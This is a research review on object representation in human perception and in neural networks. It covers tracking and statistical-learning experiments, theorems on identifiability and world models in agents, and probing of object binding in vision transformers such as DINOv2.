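Adults can recognize ducks and balls, but they also seem to keep track of things largely by where they are. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2021) describes two theories of how they do this. Zenon Pylyshyn proposed that the visual system has a small set of indexes, each of which stays on an object as it moves, like a finger resting on it, without recording its colour or shape. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues proposed object files, which are also opened on the basis of position and movement but store properties as well. This explains how onlookers can take the same "it" for a bird, then a plane, and finally Superman.

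In the standard tracking experiment, several identical items appear on a screen and a few of them flash to mark them as targets. All the items then move, and when they stop, the participant picks out the targets. Since the items look alike, only their paths distinguish them. People can track about three or four targets, even when the targets pass completely behind other things, and up to eight when the items move more slowly and crowd each other less. If the items suddenly disappear, people can report where they were and which way they were heading but find it hard to recall their shapes and colours.

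The object-reviewing task tests whether an object file also holds properties. Two shapes each briefly show a letter. The shapes then move, one of them shows a letter again, and the participant names it. People respond faster if the letter is one they saw before, and faster still if it appears on the same shape as before. Because the shapes have moved, this extra benefit must come from a link between the letter and its shape rather than from the letter's position on the screen.

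Human memory doesn't hold objects as perfect units, however. Peters and Kriegeskorte cite studies in which people forgot one property of an object while remembering another. Greff and colleagues require the features of an object to act as a unit in a network, but human memory would not meet that requirement if it were applied strictly.

### Objects defined only by statistics

The items in all of these experiments had visible edges or moved separately. Lengyel, Žalalytė and colleagues (2019) removed both cues in *Unimodal statistical learning produces multimodal object-like representations* to test whether adults could learn objects from statistics alone, and whether what they learned by sight would carry over to touch.

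The first experiment used 12 abstract black shapes, grouped into six pairs without telling participants. The two shapes of a pair always appeared together in the same arrangement. Participants watched 444 scenes for 0.7 seconds each. Every scene contained three pairs packed closely together on a grey background, with the same spacing within pairs as between them. Participants could not tell from any single scene which shapes formed a pair, but across many scenes only the paired shapes consistently appeared together.

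Participants then learned to use a robotic handle in each hand to pull apart blocks made of two coloured rectangles. Separating the rectangles took 7.5 newtons, and breaking both in half took 22.5. In the first test, each block consisted of two pairs of the abstract shapes, and participants had to pull with the smallest force they thought would pull it apart. Virtual clamps held every block together, so participants never found out whether their force was right. Someone who treated the pairs as objects should pull harder when the pull would break the pairs than when it would only separate them. In a second test, participants chose whether a real pair or a false pair, made from parts of two real pairs, looked more familiar.

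The second experiment reversed the direction of learning. A new group pulled apart blocks made of real and false pairs, which appeared equally often and looked equally consistent. Only the force needed to break them differed. Breaking a block took 22.5 newtons for two real pairs, 15 for one real and one false pair, and 7.5 when the pull went between pairs. The table gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

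| | Learned by eye | Learned by pulling |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 20 of 28 | 20 of 20 |
| Familiarity test: share correct (chance is 0.5) | 0.77 (0.67 to 0.87) | 0.60 (0.51 to 0.69) |
| Pulling test: correlation with the correct force (chance is 0) | 0.27 (0.07 to 0.47) | 0.28 (0.14 to 0.42) |

People who had only seen the shapes pulled harder, on average, when the pull would have broken a pair. Transfer from pulling to sight was weaker, and Lengyel and colleagues describe the group-level evidence for it as weak or not worth mentioning. They attribute this to a conflict in the design, since real and false pairs had appeared equally often on the screen.

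The main evidence is that people who did well on one test tended to do well on the other. Among the 23 participants questioned afterwards, the correlation between the two scores was 0.84, and 0.69 after adjusting for how many pairs each person could consciously identify. Individuals also usually pulled hardest to break the pairs they themselves found familiar.

The researchers excluded eight people from the first experiment for failing to learn the pulling task, so the result applies only to people who could do it. More importantly, all the participants already knew that single things resist being pulled apart, and the coloured rectangles reminded them of this. They learned from the statistics which shapes to count as one thing. The experiment therefore shows how people apply the concept of an object in an unfamiliar setting, but not where they get that concept.

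### The reviewers' objection

In comments that eLife published with the paper, the reviewers liked the experiments but doubted the conclusions about objects. They noted that Spelke and many others had already shown that boundaries matter, and that these experiments couldn't show how much boundaries matter compared with statistics because they had removed the boundaries. Samuel Gershman added that statistical regularity is too weak a criterion for an object. The jet of steam from a teapot is a material thing that behaves regularly and can be seen and felt, but it isn't cohesive, bounded or rigid. The reviewing editor, Jörn Diedrichsen, gave the example of himself and the trousers he often wears, which are not one object even though they regularly appear together.

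Lengyel and colleagues replied that the trousers example rests on a misunderstanding of co-occurrence, which depends both on how often things appear together and on how often each appears without the other. Trousers hang on the washing line without their owner, but their two legs always appear together. They also argued that edges are unreliable, because the edges of a zebra's stripes don't separate objects, and people see contours in the Kanizsa triangle where the image has none. They accepted that their results show only that statistics can be enough to pick out objects, and left the relative importance of statistics and boundaries to future work. In the published paper, they call Spelke's criteria possibly "sufficient" but not "necessary", and place steam on a continuum of more and less object-like things.

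The answer to the trousers example is convincing. The claim about necessity is less secure because it assumes that the pairs violated cohesion. There were gaps between the shapes, but the grey square behind them was continuous, so participants may have imagined the shapes as printed on a solid piece of material. Lengyel and colleagues also concede that a statistical grouping may have to pass further tests, including cohesion, before it becomes a real mental object.

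The result partly challenges the discontinuity view, because participants found units with no visible discontinuity at their edges. But they used those units to predict another kind of discontinuity, the place where a block would come apart when pulled. Statistics may be one way to find such discontinuities.

The reviewers also cited earlier research on representations that don't depend on any one sense, including *From Sensory Signals to Modality-Independent Conceptual Representations* (Erdogan, Yildirim and Jacobs, 2015). Its model represents an object's shape in this way, predicts from it what each sense should register, and infers the shape from the actual signals.

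### Persistence across the senses

Grouping shapes across sight and touch is different from using more than one sense to follow an object over time. Green's *The multisensory perception of persistence* reviews the evidence on whether people follow objects this way. It treats what information the perceptual system uses and what people experience as separate questions.

He relies on the bounce effect for his argument about processing. Two discs approach each other on a screen, overlap and move apart. They could have passed through each other or bounced, and which disc is which afterwards depends on which happened. In silence, most people see the discs pass through each other. When a sound plays at the moment of overlap, people see a bounce on nearly 80% of trials. One explanation is that the sound only distracts them, so the visual system misses the moment of full overlap. This fits the finding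 that flashes and taps on the skin also make people see a bounce. Another explanation is that the perceptual system treats the sound as the effect of a collision.

To separate these explanations, Massimo Grassi and Clara Casco compared a sound that fades like a real impact with one that starts equally loud but grows louder. People saw the discs bounce on nearly 80% of trials with the impact-like sound, nearly 50% with the other sound, and 20% in silence. Distraction can explain why both sounds had an effect, but not why the impact-like sound had a larger one. In another study, people saw more bounces when a flash appeared where the discs met than when it appeared on the far side of the screen, although distant flashes should distract more. Green concludes that both explanations are partly right, so the system uses sound when it determines which visible object is which.

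He finds the evidence about experience inconclusive. A clear case would be someone who sees a ball roll behind a barrier, then feels it there, and experiences it as one ball throughout. The closest experiments present a flash at one hand and a tap on the other. When the delay was 200 to 300 milliseconds, participants rated the apparent motion between the flash and the tap as highly as motion between two flashes. But many described it in causal terms, like a switch turning on a light, so they may have experienced two linked events instead of one moving thing.

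The evidence for binding across the senses is better. In a version of the object-reviewing task, people who had seen a picture of a telephone inside a moving frame responded faster to a ringing sound that belonged to the same frame. This suggests that an object file can combine what people see with what they hear. It doesn't settle the question about persistence, because participants could follow the frames by sight alone. Green suggests using the task with an object that people first see and can later only touch. Similarly, if a robot's camera and touch sensors gave matching information about a mug while both detected it, that wouldn't show that the robot represents the mug in its gripper as the one its camera detected before the lights went out.

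### Objects that nobody has seen

People also infer the existence of objects they can't sense. When a cutlery drawer won't close, they infer that a spoon is stuck behind it. Little and Gureckis describe several experiments on such inferences in *A nonparametric model of object discovery*. People can tell from the way a cloth hangs that there is a chair underneath. An object that exactly matches its background becomes visible when it passes in front of other things and hides them. Infants who see a beanbag fly over a wall from the right expect a hand to appear on the right, not the left.

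Little and Gureckis explain this as a search for causes, in which people add an object when the known ones can't explain an event, such as a cloth staying raised or a beanbag flying through the air. Their model treats this as a clustering problem in which the number of clusters isn't fixed in advance, and they report preliminary comparisons with people's judgements of real videos. It is too early to say that people work this way, but the ability itself is well supported and sets a demanding standard for a world model. An architecture with a fixed number of slots would need a spare slot for the spoon and some way to tell from the stuck drawer that the slot should be used.

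### From people to machines

Peters and Kriegeskorte compared how people and the neural networks of 2021 perceive objects. People group the parts of a thing, fill in what is hidden, keep a few objects in mind after they disappear, and roughly simulate where those objects will go. The networks that dominated computer vision at the time processed each image separately in a single pass. They could label a mug very well but could not use an earlier frame to interpret a later one, and Peters and Kriegeskorte wrote that these networks lacked any concept of an object. This description is now out of date, since models such as V-JEPA 2 take in whole stretches of video. The list of human abilities is still a useful guide to what to test, and researchers have since adapted infant looking-time experiments to AI models.

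Rutar and colleagues examined how AI researchers test for such abilities. They divide human object understanding into three capabilities: grouping the parts of a scene, predicting how objects behave, and recognising affordances, the actions an object makes possible for a particular agent. In people these capabilities depend on each other. A person must segment a surface before predicting how it will move, and its movement helps to correct the segmentation. Rutar and colleagues found that AI benchmarks can detect whether a system has individual aspects of these capabilities, but not whether it integrates the three.

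They are particularly critical of tests in which researchers give a system information that another of its capabilities should have produced, as when Liu and Chen's networks received object positions instead of images. Such a test can still answer a narrow question about prediction, but passing several narrow tests doesn't show that a system can do the whole task. A household robot could score well on labelling the pixels of a mug, predicting how a mug falls and closing its gripper around a handle, and still fail to recognize that the handle in its grip belongs to the mug that is about to tip over.

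## Formal arguments on whether prediction requires objects

People keep track of objects and predict their surroundings fairly well, but a network might predict equally well from a latent state organised in some other way. Several researchers have used argument and proof to address whether good prediction requires objects, without examining any particular network.

### Borders of predictability

The usual case for objects is that they make prediction easier. Greff and colleagues give the example of a picture of three balloons in front of a forest. If something covers half of a balloon, a viewer can guess the missing half from the visible one. If something covers a whole balloon, the viewer has no sign that it is there and would sensibly guess more trees. A viewer can predict part of a balloon well from its other parts, but poorly from its surroundings. Greff and colleagues therefore put the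 borders of objects where predictability drops. This resembles the discontinuity view, but it better handles a stripe painted on a mug. The stripe has sharp colour edges, yet a viewer can predict its motion from that of the rest of the mug.

Units with such borders can be reused in new scenes. A model of a balloon works in front of a forest or a brick wall, whereas a model of the balloon together with the trees behind it works only in that forest. Reuse can greatly reduce how much a system has to learn. Suppose a mug and a bowl can each be in 100 places and rarely affect each other. A system that learns about them separately has 200 cases to learn, while a system that treats every arrangement of the two as a separate case has 10,000.

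Greff and colleagues don't think this leads to a single correct division. Small units are easier to reuse, but large ones capture more internal regularity, and several divisions can balance the two reasonably well. Someone carrying a stack of chairs does best to treat it as one object, but someone counting the chairs needs to treat each one separately. A page of text divides into lines or into sentences, and these divisions overlap without one fitting neatly inside the other.

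The argument shows that objects are useful, but not that a network will learn them. Greff and colleagues believed that ordinary training does not produce such units, citing the failure of neural networks, as of 2020, to generalise systematically. They recommended building suitable biases into the architecture.

### What matters from a distance

AI alignment researchers who study abstraction have proposed a definition of an object based on low-level physical variables. Let X be all such variables in some region, Y the variables far away, and Z the noisy variables in between. The noise removes most of the detail about X before it reaches Y, so only some summary f(X) is relevant to Y. Formally, X and Y are independent given f(X), or I(X; Y | f(X)) = 0. For a mug, the summary would include its position, shape and colour, but not the arrangement of the grains in its clay.

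An object is a region whose boundary through space and time needs less information in its summary than slightly different boundaries would. Suppose someone lifts the mug. If the boundary moves with it, the grains stay inside, and the summary can leave out their arrangement. If the boundary stays at the same spot on the table, the mug starts inside it and ends up outside. The grains keep nearly the same arrangement, so the ones outside now are strongly correlated with the ones inside earlier, and the summary has to include all that detail.

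This addresses what makes the lifted mug the same one that stood on the table, a question the binding measure of Huang and colleagues left open. On this account, it is the same mug because its internal structure persists, regardless of where the mug is or how it looks. Two mugs of the same make also count as different objects because their grains differ. An observer only needs to know that this internal arrangement exists and lasts, not what it is.

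The proposal did not include a worked test, and parts of the definition remain unsettled. A boundary that wound around every particle touching the mug might make the summary even smaller, so the definition needs a penalty for complicated boundaries. For an observer with perfect knowledge of a deterministic world, no noise hides the grains, so the definition has to refer to the effects of interventions instead. What counts as far away also depends on which other things one wants to predict. The main limitation here is that the definition concerns the world, not the network. It determines what a distant observer needs to know about the mug and the bowl, but a network's latent state could hold the two summaries in any mixture.

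A later argument from the same line of research explains why some categories seem natural. Suppose two parts of a plant each have one unit of effort to put into holding the plant up and collecting light. If output is the square of effort, two parts that split their effort evenly produce 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 units of each output, while two specialists produce 1 unit of each. If output is the square root of effort, the even split produces about 1.4 units of each, and the specialists still produce 1. Increasing returns therefore lead to distinct types of part, such as the wood and leaves of a tree, while diminishing returns lead to parts that do both jobs, such as a blade of grass.

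A system that predicts trees would benefit from separate categories for wood and leaves, because few parts of a tree are intermediate between the two. The same reasoning may apply to the units inside a network, which could specialise if that lowers prediction error. This is a plausible argument for categories but a weak one for objects, because units could specialise in edges or textures just as well as in mugs, and a unit that responds to leaves doesn't distinguish one leaf from another.

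### Why accuracy can't choose the coordinates

A short derivation shows that accurate prediction doesn't require separate representations of objects. Let h be a model's encoder and f its dynamics function, and let xₜ and aₜ be the observation and the action at time t. Prediction is perfect if f(h(xₜ), aₜ) = h(xₜ₊₁). Now take any invertible function T that rewrites the latent state, and define a new encoder h′ = T∘h and new dynamics f′(z, a) = T(f(T⁻¹(z), a)). Without the action, f′ is simply T∘f∘T⁻¹. Then

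f′(h′(xₜ), aₜ) = T(f(T⁻¹(T(h(xₜ))), aₜ)) = T(f(h(xₜ), aₜ)) = T(h(xₜ₊₁)) = h′(xₜ₊₁).

The new model also predicts perfectly. If a decoder turns latent states back into images, it can apply T⁻¹ first and produce exactly the same images as before. The same construction works for imperfect models. Since T can thoroughly mix the information about the mug with the information about the bowl, no level of accuracy can show that a model stores them separately. *SJEPA* (Yongchao Huang, 2026) analyses the same ambiguity in joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn by predicting latent representations instead of pixels.

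Suppose two blocks sit on a line. One code stores their positions, p₁ and p₂. Another stores their mean, m = (p₁ + p₂)/2, and their difference, d = p₁ − p₂. Each code can be computed from the other, since p₁ = m + d/2 and p₂ = m − d/2. Both codes therefore allow exact prediction, but moving one block changes one number in the first code and both numbers in the second. For example, if the blocks are at 6 and 2, then m = 4 and d = 4, and moving block 1 to 7 changes m to 4.5 and d to 5.

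| Action | Change in (p₁, p₂) | Change in (m, d) |
|---|---|---|
| Move block 1 by 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 1) |
| Move block 2 by 1 | (0, 1) | (0.5, −1) |
| Move both by 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Move each by 0.5, in opposite directions | (0.5, −0.5) | (0, 1) |

The difference matters more when someone adds a third block. The position code gains one number, and moving a block by 1 still adds 1 to that block's number. If the mean covers all three blocks, moving block 1 by 1 changes the mean by a third instead of a half, so the rule learned with two blocks is wrong. If the mean still covers only the first two, block 3 needs a different format, and what the network learned about moving block 1 doesn't carry over to block 3.

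However, storing each object's position is not always the better code. Suppose a spring joins two equal blocks on a frictionless track. The mean of their positions moves at a constant speed while the difference between them oscillates, and neither affects the other. If the code stores the two positions instead, each block's motion depends on both. The mean and difference are the simpler code, and they describe the pair as one object with a location and a length, much as a world model might treat a hand and the mug it holds.

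### Assumptions that bring objects back

A proof that a model will represent objects has to assume something beyond accurate prediction. One possible assumption is sparsity, meaning that each action changes only a few of the numbers in the model's representation. Greff and colleagues mention sparse updates and independent controllability among the biases that could help a network learn separate features. With two blocks, the sparsity assumption favours representing each block's position if the available actions move one block at a time. If the actions move both blocks together or pull them apart, it favours representing the mean of the positions and the difference between them. Sparsity therefore favours units that match the system's actions, which may not be the units people use.

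The data also have to contain enough different actions. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) separates finding valid coordinates for the state from finding how the state responds to actions. It notes that actions are informative only if they vary when the state is the same. If a robot always pushes block 1 when it sees a certain arrangement, it can't learn which changes the push caused and which would have happened anyway.

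Limited capacity might also push a network towards representing objects. Ten blocks with ten possible places each have ten billion arrangements, and a small network can't memorise what happens in each. It needs a compact rule, and applying one block's rule ten times is very compact. But the code with the mean and difference is also compact, since it uses two numbers and simple arithmetic. Limited capacity therefore rules out lookup tables more clearly than it rules out codes that mix objects together.

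Huang adds a preference for latent states whose dynamics have a simple formula. The encoder could satisfy this preference trivially by giving every scene nearly the same latent state, so the method also requires the latent state to stay informative. On a simulated pendulum, learning the encoder and the equations together gave simpler equations and more accurate long predictions than fitting the equations afterwards. The learned coordinates still did not have to match the pendulum's physical ones.

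Statistical assumptions only partly narrow down which code a model learns. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) studies a joint-embedding method that keeps latent states evenly spread in all directions. If the true variables of the world are Gaussian, the method recovers them, but only up to a linear transformation. The mean and difference of two objects' positions are a linear transformation of the positions, so the guarantee doesn't distinguish a code that stores the positions from one that stores their mean and difference. If the positions are independent Gaussian variables with the same variance, then so are their sum and difference after rescaling, and the two pairs can't be told apart by their distributions alone. Recovery was weaker on trajectories from trained agents, which did not fit the Gaussian assumption.

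*DSReg* (2026) adds a further penalty during training to recover the individual variables, leaving only their order and signs undetermined. That would be enough for the blocks, but it would not solve binding in richer scenes, because nothing would group the variables by object.

The most direct assumption about objects is that each one adds its own part to the image. Suppose the two blocks are spots of light on a dark background, so that the image is the sum of one spot at p₁ and one at p₂. In the other code, which uses the mean m and difference d, the spots are at m + d/2 and m − d/2. Each position depends on both m and d, and the image generally can't be split into a part that depends only on m plus a part that depends only on d. The mean and difference therefore won't work for a decoder that has to add up separate images, one for each part of the latent state.

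### A theorem about slots

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, used a related assumption to prove what they believe is the first identifiability theorem for object-centric representations. An identifiability theorem gives conditions under which a model must recover the true hidden variables, apart from some specified ambiguity. They describe a scene by K slots with M numbers each, and an unknown function f renders these as an image. The theorem places three conditions on f:

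- It is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse, so the image determines the whole scene.
- It is compositional, meaning that in any given scene, each pixel depends on at most one slot.
- It is irreducible, meaning that nobody can divide the pixels of one object into two groups that depend on independent information.

Brady and colleagues define when two groups of pixels are independent. Let J(S) be the matrix of how much each pixel in a group S changes when each latent number changes slightly. Its rank is the number of independent quantities needed to generate those pixels locally. Two groups are independent if rank J(S₁ ∪ S₂) = rank J(S₁) + rank J(S₂). For example, the blades of a pair of scissors share a pivot, whose position takes two numbers, and each blade has its own angle. Describing one blade takes three numbers, but describing both takes only four, so the blades are dependent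 and can belong to one object. For a mug and a bowl that move freely, describing both takes as many numbers as describing each one separately and adding the counts, so they are independent.

The learned model's encoder must also be smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse. That inverse, which turns latent states back into images, must be compositional. The theorem then guarantees that each learned slot contains exactly one true slot, though the slots may be in a different order and the values in each may be transformed by an invertible function. Training needs no labels. The objects may be statistically related, as cups and saucers are, provided that every combination of latent values is possible.

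The proof depends on limited space. Suppose the mug and the bowl take three numbers each, and the model has two slots of three numbers. If the model divided the bowl's pixels between its slots, the two pieces would need more than three numbers in total, because the bowl is irreducible. The mug shares no numbers with the bowl and needs at least three more, so the total would exceed the six available. The mug and the bowl can't both go in one slot either, because together they need six numbers and a slot holds three. The only arrangement that fits is one object per slot.

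The theorem excludes the mean and difference as separate slots for the two blocks, because the pixels of each block would depend on both. But its conditions are strict. When a mug moves in front of a bowl, the pixels along the mug's edge can depend on both objects. Pixels in the mug's shadow depend on the mug's position and the table's colour, and a lamp affects nearly every pixel. Invertibility also fails if one object completely hides another, because the image then doesn't determine the scene, so the theorem doesn't cover the spoon behind the drawer.

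*Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) relaxes the requirement that training cover every combination. The training scenes must still show each object in all its possible states, and they must form a convex set in latent space, meaning that any scene on a straight line between two of them is also in the set. This is a step towards explaining how a model could handle new combinations of familiar objects.

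Brady and colleagues confirmed the theorem on synthetic data. They also tested existing object-centric models on images and found that the more compositional and invertible models were better at recovering the true slots. The theorem therefore helps explain why such models succeed or fail. It does not prove that prediction requires objects, because it assumes that the learned model has slots of the right size from the start and uses them compositionally. An ordinary network trained to predict video is not built to have either property.

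### What general agents must know

Other arguments start from what a system can do. The best-known older one is the good regulator theorem of 1970, often cited as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the theorem shows only that an optimal controller, under strong assumptions, behaves deterministically, so a controller that takes the same action in every state would count as a model.

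Richens and colleagues' own theorem is much more informative. It applies to an environment with finitely many states, all reachable from each other, whose rules don't change and whose current state the agent can see. If the agent achieves every goal made up of at most n steps with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible, its choices determine the probability P of every transition between states, with an error of at most √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For a transition that happens 70% of the time, the choices of an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 determine the probability to within 0.07.

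The proof recovers an agent's world model from its choices between goals. Suppose a robot's attempts to lift a wet mug succeed 70% of the time. The robot can choose between two goals for its next ten attempts, "at most k successes" and "more than k successes", and its first action commits it to one of them. An optimal robot chooses "more than k" up to k = 6 and "at most k" from k = 7 onwards. An observer can estimate the success rate from where the robot switches, without watching any lifts. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered accurate transition probabilities even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The method can't work for agents whose goals extend only to the next step, and Richens and colleagues prove that these agents need no world model.

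The theorem implies almost nothing about objects. Its world model is a table of probabilities that one state follows another, and the states are just labels. If two blocks can each be in ten places, there are 100 states, and numbering them in any order would leave the theorem unchanged. Someone who knew which arrangement each number stood for could work out from the table that pushing one block leaves the other in place, but the agent need not have done so. Richens and colleagues also note that an agent can be optimal at these goals without knowing the causal relations between variables within a state. They make no claim about how the agent uses its model.

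The best argument from this theorem to objects is probably based on limited capacity. An agent that handles long goals with ten blocks must encode the transitions among ten billion states, which is too many for a table. Treating the blocks separately would be efficient if they rarely affect each other. This additional step is plausible, but it is not part of the proof.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the full state, which excludes hidden objects. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and also allows agents to act at random. However, its result depends on goals that refer to the real state of the world, such as "the mug is in the cupboard". If the goals refer only to observations, such as "the camera shows a closed cupboard", an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying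 state. The way designers phrase a robot's goals therefore partly determines whether it must represent a hidden mug.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, comes closest to a result about separate records. Nayebi examines which internal distinctions an agent needs to do well on average across a family of prediction tests. When the tests fall into separate blocks, good performance favours what Nayebi calls informational modularity. For example, if some tests concerned only the mug and others only the bowl, an agent would have reason to keep information about the two apart. But whoever designs the tests chooses this division, and Nayebi points out that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Even when two successful agents converge on the same distinctions, they do so only up to an invertible recoding, so the problem of the two blocks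 returns.

### Doubts about ontologies in networks

Some alignment researchers doubt that networks need any ontology, meaning a set of objects, categories and actions that a system reasons about. Their criticism starts from a common two-stage picture of thinking, in which one part of the network, O, translates the input into the ontology and another part, R, reasons about the result. The whole network then computes F(x) = R(O(x)).

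The two-stage picture is hard to make precise. One could cut a 50-layer network after layer 10 or layer 40, and either cut gives an O and an R. If every cut is acceptable, saying that the network has an ontology adds no information. If R has to resemble symbolic reasoning, perhaps no cut qualifies, because the later layers perform much the same kind of operation as the earlier ones. The network might simply filter its input in stages, with useful abstractions spread throughout. The sceptics also suspect that the two-stage picture comes from how thinking feels to people, which is poor evidence about machines.

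One reply is that even a light sensor has an ontology, because it sorts the world into bright and dark. By that definition, ontologies are so common that having one is no evidence of objects. Another reply is that the concept is meant for future AI systems that pursue goals, which may be more orderly inside than current networks. That may be true, but the theorems about agents don't prove it.

The two-stage picture, in which perception is followed by reasoning, is only a simplification. A system's ontology is the way it divides up its model of the world, so object-level structure doesn't require a single layer where perception ends and reasoning begins. A network could gradually build up a separate record of an object, such as a mug, over many layers, and probes and interventions could still find it. The sceptics are right that nobody should assume such records exist, but that is a reason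 to look for them layer by layer.

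## Probes for object grouping in vision networks

Vision transformers are a convenient place to look for such records because they keep a vector for every image patch through all their layers. A mug usually covers many patches. If a network groups them, something in their vectors should mark them as belonging together and as separate from the bowl's patches. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, partly because researchers such as Peters and Kriegeskorte had doubted that such networks have any concept of an object. (Yihao Li also worked on Huang and colleagues' binding measure, but is not the Li who defined world models with the robot vacuum cleaner.) The team trained a probe to read whether two patches belong to the same object, a relation it calls IsSameObject.

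### Probing pairs of patches

The images came from ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined and labelled the objects. The frozen network cuts each image into 37 × 37 = 1,369 patches. In each round of training, the researchers picked 64 random patches per image and trained the probe to classify pairs of them as "same object" or "different objects".

They compared several probes, each based on a different assumption about how the network stores the relation. In the formulas below, x and y are the two patch vectors, b is a learned constant, each W is a learned set of weights, and σ converts any number into a score between 0 and 1.

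| Probe | Score | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | σ(Wx + Wy + b) | Each patch contributes separately |
| Diagonal quadratic | σ(xᵀWy + b), with W diagonal | Particular entries of the vector carry the relation |
| Full quadratic | σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b) | Combinations of many entries carry it |
| Pointwise | p · q, where p = softmax(Wx + b) and q = softmax(Wy + b) | The network first assigns each patch to a class or an object |

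A linear probe can't properly express whether two patches belong to the same object. Suppose it maps every mug patch to 3 and every bowl patch to 1, then adds the values for each pair. Two mug patches add up to 6, two bowl patches to 2, and one of each to 4. No cut-off separates 4 from both 6 and 2, and other values don't help, because the mixed pair's sum is always halfway between the sums of the two matching pairs. Multiplying the values solves the problem. If mug patches have the value +1 and bowl patches −1, the product is 1 for either matching pair and −1 for the mixed pair. With more dimensions, the same method can separate more objects.

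The quadratic form also suits attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between patches. Each attention head computes a "query" W_Q x from one patch and a "key" W_K y from another. Their dot product, xᵀW_QᵀW_K y, has the same form as the full quadratic probe and determines how much information moves from the second patch to the first. If the patch vectors contain IsSameObject in that form, the next layer could use it directly, for example to move information mainly between patches of the mug.

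### How much the probe recovers

The team ran its main tests on DINOv2-Large, a Meta network trained on unlabeled images to produce matching outputs for different views of the same picture. From the middle layers onward, the full quadratic probe was the most accurate. Its advantage over the diagonal version suggests that the relation is spread across many entries of the vector, and its advantage over the pointwise probe for classes suggests that the vectors contain more than category labels. The comparison with the pointwise probe for individual objects is harder to interpret, because that probe could handle only ten objects per image and was trained differently.

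In this dataset, 72.6% of the pairs lie on different objects, so a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. A fairer score is the share of that baseline's errors that a probe removes, (accuracy − baseline)/(100% − baseline). Huang and colleagues also use this score in their experiments. The probe on DINOv2-Large is 90.2% accurate, so it removes (90.2 − 72.6)/(100 − 72.6), or 64%, of the baseline's errors.

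| Network | What it learned to do | Best accuracy | Baseline errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Match views of one image | 90.2% | 64% |
| DINOv2-Giant | Match views of one image | 88.8% | 59% |
| DINOv2-Base | Match views of one image | 87.5% | 54% |
| DINOv2-Small | Match views of one image | 86.7% | 51% |
| Supervised ViT-L | Name the main object | 84.2% | 42% |
| CLIP | Match images to captions | 82.9% | 38% |
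| MAE | Fill in missing patches | 76.3% | 14% |

Li, Salehi and colleagues conclude that networks acquire object grouping through certain kinds of training, since all of these networks are vision transformers and MAE still did poorly. MAE's result is weaker than it looks, because a simple rule with one learned threshold on the distance between patch vectors scored 77.2%, slightly more than the probe on MAE. The ranking of the other networks is less certain. To give every network the same patches, the team enlarged the images and, for CLIP at least, split them into several smaller crops, so CLIP processed less of the scene at once than DINOv2 did.

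Other experiments contradict the claim about MAE. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained the same kind of quadratic probe on images of two identical coloured blobs that lay close together. The probe reached 99.0% on MAE and 98.7% on DINOv2, against a baseline of 50.1%. MAE can therefore group patches very well when the shapes are simple. Its poor result on photographs may be due more to clutter, or to where in the network the probe is applied, than to a general inability to group.

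The blobs also provide evidence about which cues networks use. Tartaglini and Lepori disrupted each blob's outline by rotating its patches or shuffling them within the blob. Accuracy fell to about 87% for both MAE and DINOv2. A continuous outline therefore helps, as the discontinuity view suggests, but the networks kept about three quarters of their improvement over the baseline without it. Tartaglini and Lepori also found attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that respond strongly when a curve continues from one patch into the next. Disabling five of these heads often reduced accuracy more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones, a result the researchers call positive but preliminary.

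### Identical cars

A network could correctly judge whether most pairs of patches belong to the same object just by recognising categories, such as car and boat. To test for this, the team made a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe grouped patches that looked alike. In the middle layers, it grouped the patches of each individual vehicle. In later layers, it increasingly treated all the red cars as one object.

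The team measured this change using a simpler picture of two identical cars and a boat. Up to about layer 12 of 24, the probe correctly gave most pairs with one patch on each car a score near 0. The scores then rose, and by the final layer many were close to 1. Over the same layers, the probe became better at grouping patches within each car. The network seems to replace information about which car a patch belongs to with information about what kind of thing it belongs to.

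Position probably explains much of this. Li, Salehi and colleagues prove that if two patches have identical content and identical position codes, attention gives them identical outputs. So only position can distinguish corresponding patches of two identical cars. When the team trained another probe to read each patch's coordinates, its errors increased markedly at layer 21, which fits with the network discarding precise locations towards the end.

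The team also took four identical cars and subtracted the vectors of the first car's patches from those of the corresponding patches on the others. The differences formed three well-separated clusters, one for each of the other cars. The researchers interpret these clusters as evidence of a compact code for object identity. However, all the patches of one car are shifted by the same distance from those of the first car, so a network that recorded only location could also produce such clusters. The result shows that the middle layers can distinguish identical objects, though they may do so by location alone. The test also used only a handful of constructed images.

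### Shuffling and injecting the signal

The team also intervened on the network to test whether it uses the signal. They assumed that each patch vector is the sum of a feature part, which describes the patch, and a binding part, which indicates the object the patch belongs to. They used the trained probe to estimate the binding part at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large.

In one intervention, the researchers shuffled the binding parts at random among the patches of an image. In the other, they added correct information from the human-drawn outlines by replacing each binding part b with (1 − α)·b̄ + α·b, where b̄ is the average binding part over all patches of the same object. With α = 1 nothing changes, and with α = 0 every patch of an object has the same binding part.

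They then retrained a simple layer to outline regions by category, such as all the cars together, and another to outline individual objects. The table gives the average percentage overlap with the correct regions. It also gives the network's loss on its original training task, where lower is better.

| | Unchanged | Half shuffled | All shuffled | Half injected (α = 0.5) | Fully injected (α = 0) |
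|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap by category | 44.1 | 41.0 | 39.2 | 44.9 | 43.6 |
| Overlap by object | 35.1 | 31.4 | 28.2 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| Original training loss | 0.618 | 0.659 | 0.675 | not measured | not measured |

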